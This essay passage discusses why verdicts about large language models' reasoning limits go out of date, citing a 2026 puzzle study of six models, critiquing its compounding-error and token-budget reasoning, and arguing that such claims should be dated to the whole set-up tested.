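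Such a verdict most often becomes outdated because new models are released. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, gave nine kinds of puzzle to six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. On River Crossing, these two handled the harder levels, while the others often failed. Every model still failed somewhere, but in different places. GPT-5 Pro was the best at logic problems with many interlocking conditions, yet it failed a level of the Tower of Hanoi that Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed. Because the limits vary by puzzle and model, they don't look like a single barrier to reasoning.

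Utsho and colleagues argue that a sudden drop in accuracy is a sign of pattern matching, because real reasoning should get worse gradually. But their own formula gives the chance of getting a long solution right as the accuracy per step raised to the power of the number of steps, which predicts a steep drop for any solver that makes occasional mistakes. They also kept the token budget fixed as the puzzles grew and counted running out of it as a collapse, so some of the failures they report may have the cause Lawsen suspected in the Apple study.

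A verdict can also become outdated without a new model. Meyerson and colleagues published their million-move solution only five months after the Apple paper, using a new harness and fairly modest models. The date therefore has to apply to the whole set-up, including the tools and methods available at the time.

Keeping the test items private makes it easy to repeat the test on new models. If a model released in March 2027 glosses 15 of the linguist's 20 sentences correctly, her December claim will still be true of the models she tested, but nobody should repeat it as a claim about current models.
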